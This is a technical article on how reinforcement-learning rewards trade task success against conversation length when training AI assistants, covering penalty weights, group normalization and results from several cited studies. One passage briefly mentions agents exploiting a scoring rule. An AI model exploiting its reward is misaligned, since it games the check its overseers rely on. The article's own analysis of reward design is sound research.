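# Fixed penalty weights, success gates and constraints for trading efficiency against task success in training AI assistants

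## Two goals and one training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and an update makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. AI developers use it to turn large language models, programs that write text one small piece or *token* at a time, into assistants that help people over the course of a conversation. Such an assistant should complete the user's task, but it shouldn't take twelve messages when three would do, since every message takes up the user's time and the operator's computing power. Because the reward is a single number, designers have to combine task success and efficiency in it. They have three main ways to do this: subtract a penalty for the resources used, at a fixed weight; apply the penalty only when the task succeeds; or set a limit on resource use and let training find the penalty weight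 that keeps the assistant within it.

### Training on whole conversations

A reply can look helpful by itself without moving the conversation forward, so some developers score complete conversations instead. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward that combines task success with the user's time.

Training of this kind runs in a loop. The assistant at any moment is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next message or action. Because it picks by chance, the same opening request can lead to quite different conversations. The training program has the policy attempt one task several times over. Each complete conversation is a *rollout*, and it gets its score after it ends. An update then raises the probability of the messages in the better rollouts and lowers it for the worse ones, and the loop starts again with the slightly changed policy.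 In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[R(τ)],

the average reward R over tasks and over the rollouts τ that π produces on them.

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained customer-service agents this way on 165 tasks. The agents could look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. Each task got eight rollouts of at most 30 turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. A rollout earned 1 if the agent completed the task in accordance with its instructions and 0 otherwise, regardless of the route it took. The update applied only to the tokens the agent wrote, not to the user's messages or the database's output.

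The customer in those rollouts was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers use *simulated users* like this because conversations with real people are expensive to collect and hard to repeat. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a goal taken from a log of real conversations and hid it from the assistant. Two other language models, which did see the goal, scored the finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. Hiding the goal matters for efficiency because an assistant that knew from the start what the user wanted would have no reason to ask.

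A serious worry is that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, kept the agent fixed and changed only the user. The agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer. Off-the-shelf models are trained to be helpful and explicit, and they stay that way when they play a customer. The choice of simulator also affects training. In a study with 283 participants, Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained against a role-playing model won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while one trained against a simulator fine-tuned on human messages won 58%. However, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, reported that their agents sometimes did better with real people, who volunteered guidance. It is hard to guess which way simulated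 users will skew the balance between success and turns. A simulated user who explains everything up front leaves the assistant little to ask about, while one with endless patience makes questions seem to have no downside.

### Why a question is both a cost and a saving

*Task success* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the user's task was done. It can come from unit tests for code or from a judge model for an essay, but in both cases the designer chooses what counts. Zhao and colleagues, for example, dropped the requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. *Efficiency cost* is what a rollout uses up, measured in turns, tokens, questions or tool calls. The choice of unit can matter, because a rollout with fewer turns may still use more tokens.

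Suppose a user who wants the total spent by each customer writes, "Can you write me a function to process the orders list?" *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how well coding assistants handle ambiguity, creates requests like this by replacing the goal of a clear task with a phrase such as "process the data". An assistant that asks what "process" means delivers the function on the second turn. An assistant that guesses delivers on the first turn, and if it guesses right, asking would have wasted a turn. If it guesses wrong, the user may correct it and get the right function on the second turn, but only after reading a page of useless code. Or the user may give up or run the wrong function without noticing, in which case the conversation is short but the task has failed.

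In this example, the guesser never takes more turns than the asker. Comparing them by tokens gives a different result, and comparing them by task success gives a third.

Measurements on coding agents show the same tension. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real software issues with most of the detail removed and let them question a simulated user who had the full text. Asking raised the share of issues solved for every model tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, reached 89% of its success rate on the complete issues, but its average number of working steps (edits, commands and so on) rose from 65 to 75. Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 steps with or without questions. None of the models asked unless the prompt told them to, and most were poor at telling a vague issue from a clear one. The second weakness is a problem for designers because asking about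 a clear issue adds effort without any benefit.

Asking more questions also does not always increase success. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that a coding agent solved 22.4% of vague issues with no questions and 41.6% when it had the full issue. When a small model they had trained asked questions for the agent, the agent solved 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the agent solved 35.6% with 5.1. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them.

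### From scores to reinforcement

Whether a rollout's reward is good depends on the task. A reward of 0.6 is excellent where most attempts earn 0.2 but poor where most earn 0.9. Training updates therefore use the *advantage*, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a measure of how good an output is relative to the average. A positive advantage makes the messages in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger its magnitude, the larger the change.

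A widespread method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gets the average from the group of rollouts on the same task. For n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the rewards spread. This step is *group normalization*.

Suppose, for example, that the policy attempts the orders request eight times. In four attempts it asks a question first and succeeds every time, and in the other four it guesses and succeeds once. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success therefore gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantage averages +0.77 across the attempts with a question and −0.77 across the guesses, so the policy shifts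 towards asking even though nobody labelled questions as good.

The lucky guess also got an advantage of +0.77, the same as the successes that took twice as many turns, because the reward depends only on task success. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt took two turns and another took ten. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate web browsers, discards such groups.

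In the same system, every turn of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a useful question and a pointless "Shall I go ahead?" in one successful conversation are reinforced equally. Training can distinguish them only by comparing rollouts with and without the pointless turn, and only if those rollouts receive different rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always failed or nearly always solved. When seven of eight attempts fail, the lone success gets an advantage of 2.65; when four of eight succeed, each success gets 1. Lambert describes a variant that keeps the subtraction but drops the division, which removes this extra weight. It also weakens the signal from the hardest tasks, where a single success may be the most useful attempt in the batch. If the reward includes a cost term, the normalization rescales that too.

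All of this takes one number per rollout as its input, as Qian and colleagues state explicitly. Their environments give small rewards as the conversation progresses, and the simplest total is the plain sum. They also tried a discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which the subscript is now the turn and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 for finishing the task counts as 0.90 on turn two and 0.48 on turn eight. Discounting can therefore favor speed without a separate penalty term, although the designer then sets the penalty for extra turns through γ, where it is harder to see.

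### Three policies to choose from

In the standard definition, given by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If each policy is better on a different objective, neither dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*.

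The coding results above contain a case of each kind. The question-asking model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained dominates GPT-5 because it solves slightly more issues and asks two fewer questions. (The difference in success is three issues out of 250, so the real gain is in the questions.) It does not dominate the agent that asks nothing, which solves far fewer issues but requires no effort from the user. Moving from GPT-5's position to the frontier required no sacrifice, but going from no questions to three is a trade, and somebody has to decide whether the extra solved issues are worth the user's effort.

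An invented example with three policies keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Policy | Task success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 |
| B | 0.72 | 5 |
| C | 0.90 | 8 |

Policy A mostly answers at once, policy C asks about everything that could matter, and policy B is somewhere between. On a chart with turns on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis, A is at the lower left, C is at the upper right, and B is in the middle, a little below the straight line from A to C, which is at 0.75 at five turns. Among these three, policies that take more turns also have higher success, so none dominates another. A fourth policy with success 0.70 and six turns would be dominated by B, which has higher success and takes fewer turns.

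Across 100 conversations, A solves 60 tasks in 200 turns, B solves 72 in 500, and C solves 90 in 800. Moving from A to B adds 25 turns for each extra task solved, and moving from B to C adds about 17.

A designer could reasonably want A, B or C. A suits a service where a failed attempt does little harm and users leave after a couple of messages. B suits users who will tolerate about five turns at most. C suits a service where a wrong answer is expensive, such as changing a flight booking. Choosing among them requires a rule for converting success and turns into one measure of value, which the chart does not provide. Hayes and colleagues call this rule a utility function, and the three training methods differ in how the designer expresses it.

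### The three methods in one line each

Write S(τ) for the task success of a rollout and K(τ) for its efficiency cost, here the number of turns.

The *weighted sum* subtracts the cost from every rollout:

R(τ) = S(τ) − w·K(τ).

The designer fixes w, the *penalty coefficient*, before training. Hayes and colleagues give a more general form, in which each objective has its own positive weight and the weights add up to 1. Dividing through by the weight on success gives the formula above without changing the ranking of policies, so w is the amount of task success that one turn cancels out. At w = 0.05, twenty turns cancel out one solved task.

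The *success-gated penalty* subtracts the cost only if the task succeeded:

R(τ) = S(τ) − w·K(τ)·G(τ), where G(τ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

With w again at 0.05, a success in four turns receives a reward of 0.80 under both rules. A failure in four turns receives −0.20 under the weighted sum and 0 under the gate. If success is graded on a scale, the designer also has to choose the score at which the gate opens.

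The third method sets a *budget* b, an upper limit on average cost, and leaves w out of the designer's hands:

maximize E[S(τ)] subject to E[K(τ)] ≤ b.

Policies A and B meet a budget of five turns, but C does not. The budget applies to the average, so a single conversation may run to nine turns if others are short enough to compensate. During training, the program still subtracts a weighted penalty, but the weight is now a *multiplier* that rises while the average is over budget and falls when it is under.

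## Rewards that subtract a cost at a fixed weight

The penalty coefficient w in the weighted sum sets how much task success is worth one unit of cost. At 0.05 per turn, an assistant that cuts one turn from its average conversation earns the same average reward as before if its success rate also falls by five percentage points. Per-token coefficients are tiny, so they are easier to read as rates per 100 tokens. For example, 0.0005 per token is 0.05 per 100 tokens.

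In the invented example above, policy C takes six more turns per conversation than policy A and has a success rate 0.30 higher, a gain of 0.05 per extra turn. A penalty below 0.05 per turn therefore favors C, and a higher one favors A. Whoever sets w decides, perhaps without realizing it, whether 30 more solved tasks per hundred conversations are worth 600 more turns of users' time.

Only the ratio between the reward for success and the penalty per turn matters here. Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems in the 2010s used larger numbers. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), which trained a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, gave 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtracted one point per turn. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes,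 Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) kept those values as their default for consistency with earlier work, although they found that better weights differ between domains. *AgentGraph* (2019) still used the formula to score systems on a benchmark.

Dividing by 20 puts success back on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a heavy penalty of 0.05 per turn. With the default weights, the dialogues that Ultes and colleagues simulated took 6.4 to 8.5 turns on average, depending on the domain, so the penalty in a typical dialogue equalled between a third and two fifths of the reward for success.

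### A token penalty with a cap

Training methods for language models more often put the price on tokens. CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, scores a conversation as

R = S − min(w·T, 1) + I,

where S is task success, T is the number of tokens that the user reads and writes, and I is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for how engaging the conversation was. The penalty grows with every token until it reaches 1, and then it stops growing. Wu and colleagues added this cap to keep the penalty in balance with the other two terms.

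They set w to 0.0001 for editing documents and to 0.0005 for coding and math, which is 0.01 and 0.05 per 100 tokens. The penalty therefore reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for the other two tasks. They used a smaller weight for documents because document lengths vary a lot, so a larger one would easily push the penalty to the cap. Their reported lengths support this, since document conversations averaged between 2,000 and 2,490 tokens and the average one would receive the maximum penalty at 0.0005. Because this reason concerns only the formula, the fivefold difference in weight is not evidence of how much users mind extra reading in each task.

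The cap does help when success is all or nothing, as in math, because length alone can never make a solved problem score lower than a failed one. The solved problem earns at least 1 − 1 = 0, and the failed one earns 0 minus its own penalty. Without the cap, a correct answer after 6,000 tokens would earn 1 − 3 = −2, and the assistant would earn more by failing quickly.

The drawback is that tokens beyond the cap add nothing to the penalty. A coding conversation of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5 and one of 1,900 loses 0.95, but conversations of 2,500 and 6,000 tokens both lose 1. If every attempt at a task runs past 2,000 tokens, they all get the same deduction, which cancels out when training compares them. An assistant that usually takes 5,000 tokens gets no extra reward for cutting down to 3,000. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the longest conversations, where users would presumably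 most like it to work.

It is hard to say how often this happened in training. In the final tests, math conversations averaged 3,400 tokens for the untrained model and 2,370 for the best trained one, both above the cap. Coding conversations averaged 1,590 and 1,310, both below it. However, training scored each candidate reply by simulating at most two further turns, three times, and averaging the rewards, so replies near the start of a conversation were scored while the total was still low. On the other hand, the reported counts cover only the assistant's text, while the penalty also covers the user's.

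The preferred replies in the math training data had an average reward of 0.863. If the penalty had been 1 for every conversation, success and engagement would have had to add up to about 1.86 on average, out of a possible 2. Many of those conversations were therefore probably shorter than 2,000 tokens.

Wu helped produce verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in an open-source training library. Its math example uses a coefficient of 0.0001, a fifth of the value in the paper, and the guide gives no reason for the change.

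### What CollabLLM's results can and can't say about the penalty

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and tested it with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The figures below compare the untrained model with the version trained on pairs of better and worse replies from its own simulated conversations. They measured success on document tasks by similarity to a reference article, on coding tasks by the share of code that passed its tests, and on math problems by correct answers.

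| Task | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Assistant tokens, untrained | Assistant tokens, trained | Engagement, untrained | Engagement, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 32.2 | 36.8 | 2,490 | 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Coding | 9.3 | 13.0 | 1,590 | 1,310 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Math | 11.0 | 16.5 | 3,400 | 2,370 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The trained model did better than the untrained one on every measure, but it is unclear how much of the shortening is due to the token penalty. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions and be concise cut math conversations to 2,900 tokens, about half the reduction achieved by the trained model.

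Judging by the coefficients, the penalty seems to have played a small part in the document task. Multiplying each improvement by its weight in the reward gives about 0.05 for the better documents, 0.05 for the 490 tokens saved and 0.46 for engagement. These figures are approximate because the test conversations were complete and the training ones were not. Most of the gain came from the engagement term, which is unrelated to length and may well favor asking more questions.

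Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, an untrained model, or a model instructed to ask questions. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than the others. They spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model and 15.6% less than those who used the model instructed to ask questions. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the time saved probably came more from quicker exchanges than from fewer of them. At least one participant complained that the trained model asked for information it already had.

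These are good results for the method as a whole, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the coefficient w. The trained assistant differs from the assistants it was compared with in the engagement score, the simulated future turns and the training data, as well as the token penalty. Wu and colleagues compared several reward designs on documents, but the only step that adds the token penalty also adds the engagement score. They report no run that sets w to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged.

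### A weight of 0.01 against a weight of zero

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, do report such runs. Their method, CToM, trains an assistant to predict how the user will respond to a draft. If the assistant predicts a complaint, it revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. At each turn it can also ask a question or submit its last draft as final. The assistant was Qwen3-8B and the simulated user was Qwen3-32B, both open-weight models from Alibaba.

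The effort cost has three parts:

C = 0.5·n/N + 0.1·min(1, U/Bᵤ) + 0.4·min(1, A/Bₐ).

Here n is the number of user messages and N is the maximum number of turns, which is 4 for math and 6 for coding and writing. U counts the tokens the user writes, and A counts the tokens the assistant shows. Bₐ and Bᵤ are the token budgets for a single turn. Bₐ is 1,024 for math, 600 for coding and 900 for writing, while Bᵤ is 332 for math and 2,000 for coding and writing. Hidden drafts do not count because the user never reads them, so the formula leaves out the computing power they use.

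The reward is S − 0.01·C. C lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.01 per conversation, or one point on a 100-point scale. Each turn lowers the reward by 0.01 × 0.5/4 = 0.00125 in math and by 0.00083 in coding and writing. Conversations end after four turns, while offsetting the reward for one solved math problem would take 800.

This formula also has caps, which take effect early because it divides the whole conversation's tokens by the budget for one turn. On writing tasks, the average conversation has 960 visible assistant tokens with the penalty and 1,396 without it. Both averages exceed the 900-token cap, so in many of these conversations more assistant text adds no penalty, and most of the remaining pressure comes from the penalty on each turn.

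Zeng and colleagues trained the assistant with effort weights of 0.01 and 0, each with and without the extra training on predicting replies, which gives two comparisons per task. The scores in the table are out of 100 and measure problems solved for math, tests passed for coding, and word overlap with a reference article for writing. The figure after each ± is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average.

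| Task | Prediction training | Effort weight | Score | Turns | Assistant tokens | User replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | yes | 0.01 | 79.62 ± 1.65 | 1.78 ± 0.05 | 541 ± 32 | 2.24 ± 0.05 |
| Math | yes | 0 | 82.16 ± 1.62 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | 871 ± 45 | 2.23 ± 0.05 |
| Math | no | 0.01 | 77.81 ± 1.77 | 1.66 ± 0.05 | 290 ± 28 | 2.28 ± 0.04 |
| Math | no | 0 | 77.19 ± 1.75 | 1.73 ± 0.05 | 581 ± 32 | 2.42 ± 0.04 |
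| Coding | yes | 0.01 | 51.05 ± 3.08 | 3.57 ± 0.08 | 460 ± 26 | 2.57 ± 0.08 |
| Coding | yes | 0 | 54.42 ± 3.19 | 3.98 ± 0.07 | 527 ± 27 | 2.98 ± 0.07 |
| Coding | no | 0.01 | 46.98 ± 3.13 | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 571 ± 32 | 2.78 ± 0.08 |
| Coding | no | 0 | 48.11 ± 3.15 | 4.29 ± 0.07 | 550 ± 26 | 3.29 ± 0.07 |
| Writing | yes | 0.01 | 19.08 ± 0.51 | 4.89 ± 0.09 | 960 ± 39 | 3.89 ± 0.09 |
| Writing | yes | 0 | 19.18 ± 0.40 | 6.00 ± 0.00 | 1,396 ± 48 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
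| Writing | no | 0.01 | 18.03 ± 0.44 | 5.69 ± 0.06 | 1,198 ± 61 | 4.69 ± 0.06 |
| Writing | no | 0 | 18.07 ± 0.35 | 5.79 ± 0.05 | 1,168 ± 44 | 4.79 ± 0.05 |

The reply counts for math look too high compared with the turn counts because they exclude conversations in which the user never had to reply. About two thirds of math conversations ended after the first answer.

A reasonable test is whether a difference is more than twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. None of the six differences in score passes, but several differences in length pass easily. In math, the penalty cut the visible text by 330 tokens with prediction training and by 291 without it. It did not clearly reduce the number of turns, which makes sense because a math conversation ends as soon as a correct answer appears, so the main way to save a turn is to be right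 sooner. In coding, the penalty reduced turns by about 0.4 in one comparison and 0.5 in the other, with a matching drop in user replies but no clear change in tokens.

On writing tasks, unusually, the penalty had a detectable effect only when combined with prediction training. It then reduced conversations by 1.1 turns, 1.1 user replies and 436 tokens, and cut what the user had to type from 113 tokens to 87.

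Perhaps the penalty works on writing only when the assistant has also learned to foresee complaints. But Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once, and their standard errors account for the sampling of test conversations, not for variation between training runs. One unusual run out of the four would produce the same pattern.

The scores fail the test, but with prediction training, the versions without a penalty scored 2.5 points higher in math and 3.4 points higher in coding. The penalty can take at most one point from any conversation, so an assistant that gave up 2.5 points to avoid it would lower its own reward. If those gaps are real, the penalty's weight does not explain them, and the penalty must have interfered with learning in some way. The gaps may well be due to chance. In the runs without prediction training, they are at most 1.1 points and do not all go in the same direction.

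The experiment is good evidence that a weight of 0.01 can shorten conversations, but weak evidence about how much the shortening reduces task success. Such a small weight can matter because group normalization can magnify a small term, as the next section explains. Comparing the versions task by task would measure the effect on success more precisely, but the published errors do not allow it.

### A price of zero

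Many developers leave out the penalty. Zhao and colleagues, for example, rewarded their customer-service agents only for success, which is equivalent to setting w to 0 in the weighted sum. They argue that elaborate rewards can discourage an agent from trying things out, and that rewarding only task completion gives it less opportunity to exploit the scoring rule.

With no penalty on turns, the average rollout grew at first and then settled at about 21 to 23 turns, short of the limit of 30. The agents also made less use of some tools that contributed little, such as one for writing down their thoughts. Conversations therefore don't necessarily keep growing when turns carry no penalty. In Zeng and colleagues' writing task, however, every conversation ran to the six-turn limit when the assistant had prediction training and no penalty. The results probably differ because a booking change is finished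 at some point, whereas a simulated author can always name one more thing missing from the article.

A limit on turns is also a kind of penalty, but it applies all at once. With a limit of 30 turns, an agent can use a 29th turn without penalty, but it fails the task if it needs a 31st.

### Comparing the exchange rates

The table scales each reward so that full success is worth 1. The per-token penalties apply only below the caps. Wu and colleagues penalize every token the user reads and writes, and Zeng and colleagues penalize the tokens in the assistant's visible text.

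| Reward | Task | Price of one turn | Price of 100 tokens | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 for success, −1 per turn | Spoken dialogue | 0.05 | none | no cap |
| Wu and colleagues | Documents | none | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Coding, math | none | 0.05 | 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Math | 0.00125 | 0.00039 | 0.01 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Coding | 0.00083 | 0.00067 | 0.01 |
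| Zeng and colleagues | Writing | 0.00083 | 0.00044 | 0.01 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Customer service | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two language-model systems with a penalty drew their tasks from the same collections of math problems, coding problems and articles. Yet Wu and colleagues' reward penalized 100 tokens 128 times as heavily as Zeng and colleagues' did in math, 75 times as heavily in coding and about 22 times as heavily in writing. Wu and colleagues did not penalize turns directly, but each turn adds tokens. Their training conversations averaged about five turns. If the test conversations were about as long, each turn lowered the reward by very roughly 0.04 in document editing, 0.13 in coding and 0.24 in math. The first figure is close to the old dialogue convention, and the other two are well above it.

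None of these designers started from a measurement of what a user's time is worth. Wu and colleagues chose a coefficient that would keep the penalty below its cap, and Zeng and colleagues divided each cost by a maximum and multiplied the total by 0.01. Under the second procedure, the penalty in coding for 100 tokens that the user types is 0.00005, about a thirteenth of the penalty for 100 tokens that the user reads, although typing is surely more work. Each user message also adds the penalty for a turn, which makes up for some of this difference. The penalty for typed tokens is low because they are given a small share of the total cost and are divided by a large maximum.

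The success scales also differ, so the same coefficient can be lenient on one task and severe on another. In math, solving the problem raises the score from 0 to 1. In writing, the untrained model scored 0.137 and the best trained version 0.192, a gain of about 0.055. A penalty of 0.05 per turn would be moderate in math, but in writing one extra turn would cancel nearly all of that gain.

Other terms in the reward can also offset the penalty. In CollabLLM's coding task, an increase of 0.2 in the engagement score offsets the penalty for 400 tokens. *PARL-MT* (Chai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed amount for each action its tool-using agent takes, but adds a bonus for each action in the right format and another for each valid function call. An extra action that earns both bonuses lowers the reward only if the penalty is larger than their sum. *PARL-MT* does not report the size of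 the penalty, so its system cannot go in the table.

The penalty weight determines which of two writing assistants from Zeng and colleagues is better. The one they trained with the same reward but an ordinary prompt wrote a single draft without asking anything, and scored 17.92 after one turn and 353 tokens. The full CToM assistant scored 19.08 after 4.89 turns and 960 tokens. The gap of 1.2 points is about twice its standard error. On the 0-to-1 scale, CToM gained 0.012 in success but used nearly four more turns and 607 more tokens. With Zeng and colleagues' own weights, the penalty for the extra length is about 0.006, so CToM is better. The penalty rises to 0.06 with Wu and colleagues' weight for documents and 0.19 with the old dialogue weight, and under either one the single-draft assistant is better by a wide margin. If only turns were penalized, the two would tie at about 0.003 per turn.

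## How the size of the coefficient changes what is learned

The exchange rates above describe rewards, but training updates use advantages. Group normalization divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the penalty coefficient w, so in some groups w cancels out.

### When the coefficient cancels

Suppose a policy fails all four attempts at a task, with unweighted efficiency penalties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. (The penalty could be the number of turns divided by the maximum allowed.) Each attempt's reward is −w times its penalty.

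| Cost | Reward at w = 0.01 | Reward at w = 0.1 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.002 | −0.02 | +1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.004 | −0.04 | +0.45 |
| 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | −0.008 | −0.08 | −1.34 |

Raising w from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the differences between rewards ten times larger, but it does the same to their standard deviation. In symbols,

Aᵢ = (−w·Kᵢ + w·mean(K)) / (w·std(K)) = (mean(K) − Kᵢ) / std(K),

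and w has disappeared. The quickest failure gets an advantage of +1.34, which is more than a success gets when half the group succeeds. Training therefore makes its messages more likely, although it achieved nothing. A weight of 0.0001 would have the same effect, and only a weight of exactly zero avoids it. (Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only if the penalties are about as tiny.)

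If all four attempts succeed, every reward and the mean are 1 higher, so the advantages are still those in the table. The result is more desirable here because training favors the quickest success.

If the attempts with costs 0.4 and 0.8 succeed and the other two fail, then at w = 0.01 the successes get advantages of 1.004 and 0.996, and the failures get −0.996 and −1.004. The two successes differ by 0.008, whereas the same two costs produced a difference of 1.79 in the all-success group. At w = 0.1 they differ by 0.08. The small weight has almost no effect here because the gap between success and failure now determines the standard deviation.

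The effective weight on cost is therefore w divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With w at 0.01, the effective weight is about 0.02 when half the attempts succeed and 0.03 when seven of eight do. If all eight succeed and costs are as spread out as in the example, it rises to about 4.5, which makes the pressure to be brief about 150 times stronger than with seven successes.

How often all eight rollouts in a group have the same outcome depends on the policy's success rate. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups if the policy solves the task half the time, but in 43% if it solves the task 90% of the time. At the 90% success rate, these uniform groups supply about 99% of the total pressure on cost when w = 0.01, and doubling w changes the total by less than 1%. This is how a weight as small as Zeng and colleagues' 0.01 can shorten conversations. The effect is weaker when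 success is scored on a scale, as in their writing task, because rollouts then get different scores even when all are good or all are bad.

If training shortens attempts too far in a group where all of them succeed, some start to fail, the group becomes mixed, and the success signal dominates again. In a group where all attempts fail, nothing similar limits the shortening, because a shorter failure is still a failure and training keeps favoring it.

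### A small penalty on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, looked for this effect in single responses to math problems. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with 16 attempts per problem. In every run, correct answers could earn a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. They set the weight on the length of wrong answers to 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and ran the zero setting twice. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the test problems using an average of 5,553 tokens.

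| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy, step 600 | Tokens, step 600 | Accuracy, step 1,200 | Tokens, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.0% | 3,937 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 80.6% | 1,634 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,598 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 1,823 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 2,912 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and the one with the largest weight collapsed last. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed. A coefficient that cancels would explain why the order of collapse didn't follow the size of the weight, but so would chance. If the weight made no difference and four of the five runs were bound to collapse, the survivor would still be a run without the penalty 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report that other rewards with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed,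 which strengthens their case.

Their explanation has two problems. First, they argue that the advantages in an all-wrong group grow without limit as the answers become equally long, but their own calculation for two answers gives a magnitude of 1 however small the difference. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. The advantage per token of difference does grow, so a difference of five tokens can produce as large an advantage as a difference of five thousand. Second, the reward formula they print for these runs deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the reverse of the penalty they analyze. If the training code followed the printed formula, something else caused the collapse.

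The intermediate results are useful whichever formula the code used. Four of the five runs had a checkpoint, between steps 400 and 800, at which the average length was 2,780 to 2,980 tokens and accuracy was 87% to 88%. Near 1,800 tokens, two runs scored 83% and 84%. Near 1,000, accuracy was between 56% and 68%. So whatever the weight, average length could fall by almost half with little loss of accuracy, but after that accuracy dropped quickly. The runs differed mainly in how soon they reached a given length, so when a designer stops training may matter as much as the coefficient.

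### Keeping correct answers above the average

In mixed groups, a large coefficient can push the reward of a long correct rollout below the group mean, and training then makes that correct answer less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty moves a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, prevent this by recalculating the coefficient for every group. They penalize only correct answers, and only for tokens beyond an estimated best length for the problem. Let Kᵢ be that excess, with K = 0 for wrong answers, and let e be the share of attempts that are wrong. The longest correct answer has a non-negative advantage if

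1 − w·max(K) ≥ (1 − e) − w·mean(K),

which gives

w ≤ e / (max(K) − mean(K)).

SmartThinker sets w to this upper bound. Suppose three of four attempts succeed, with excess costs of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The failure rate e is then 0.25, the mean excess is 0.3 (counting the failure as 0), and the bound is 0.25/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.6, so the longest success has an advantage of zero. At w = 1, its reward would be 0.2, below the mean of 0.45, and training would discourage it.

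If every attempt succeeds, e is zero and so is the coefficient. It has to be zero because, when all successes earn the same reward, any penalty that distinguishes the answers puts some of them below the mean. The method therefore stops shortening answers on tasks the policy always solves, where there may be the most to cut. For example, an assistant that reliably handles a simple request in eight turns would not be trained to handle it in two.

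The estimate of the best length uses the mean and variance of two sets of lengths, those of all attempts and those of the correct ones, and assumes that both sets follow a bell curve. With eight attempts per problem, those variances must be noisy. In a check with 64 answers per problem, the lengths passed the stricter of two tests for a bell curve on only 20% of problems.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with a fixed coefficient of 0.001 per excess token, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters:

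| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 9,980 |
| Fixed coefficient, 0.001 | 57.5% | 3,644 |
| SmartThinker | 61.9% | 5,169 |

The fixed coefficient cut more tokens than the adaptive one but lost accuracy. Its value, 0.001, was very severe. A correct answer more than 1,000 tokens over the estimated best length scored lower than a wrong answer, and the model's answers were several thousand tokens long. A smaller fixed value might well have produced longer and more accurate answers. The comparison therefore shows that a badly chosen fixed coefficient does worse than an adaptive one, but it doesn't show how a well-chosen one would do.

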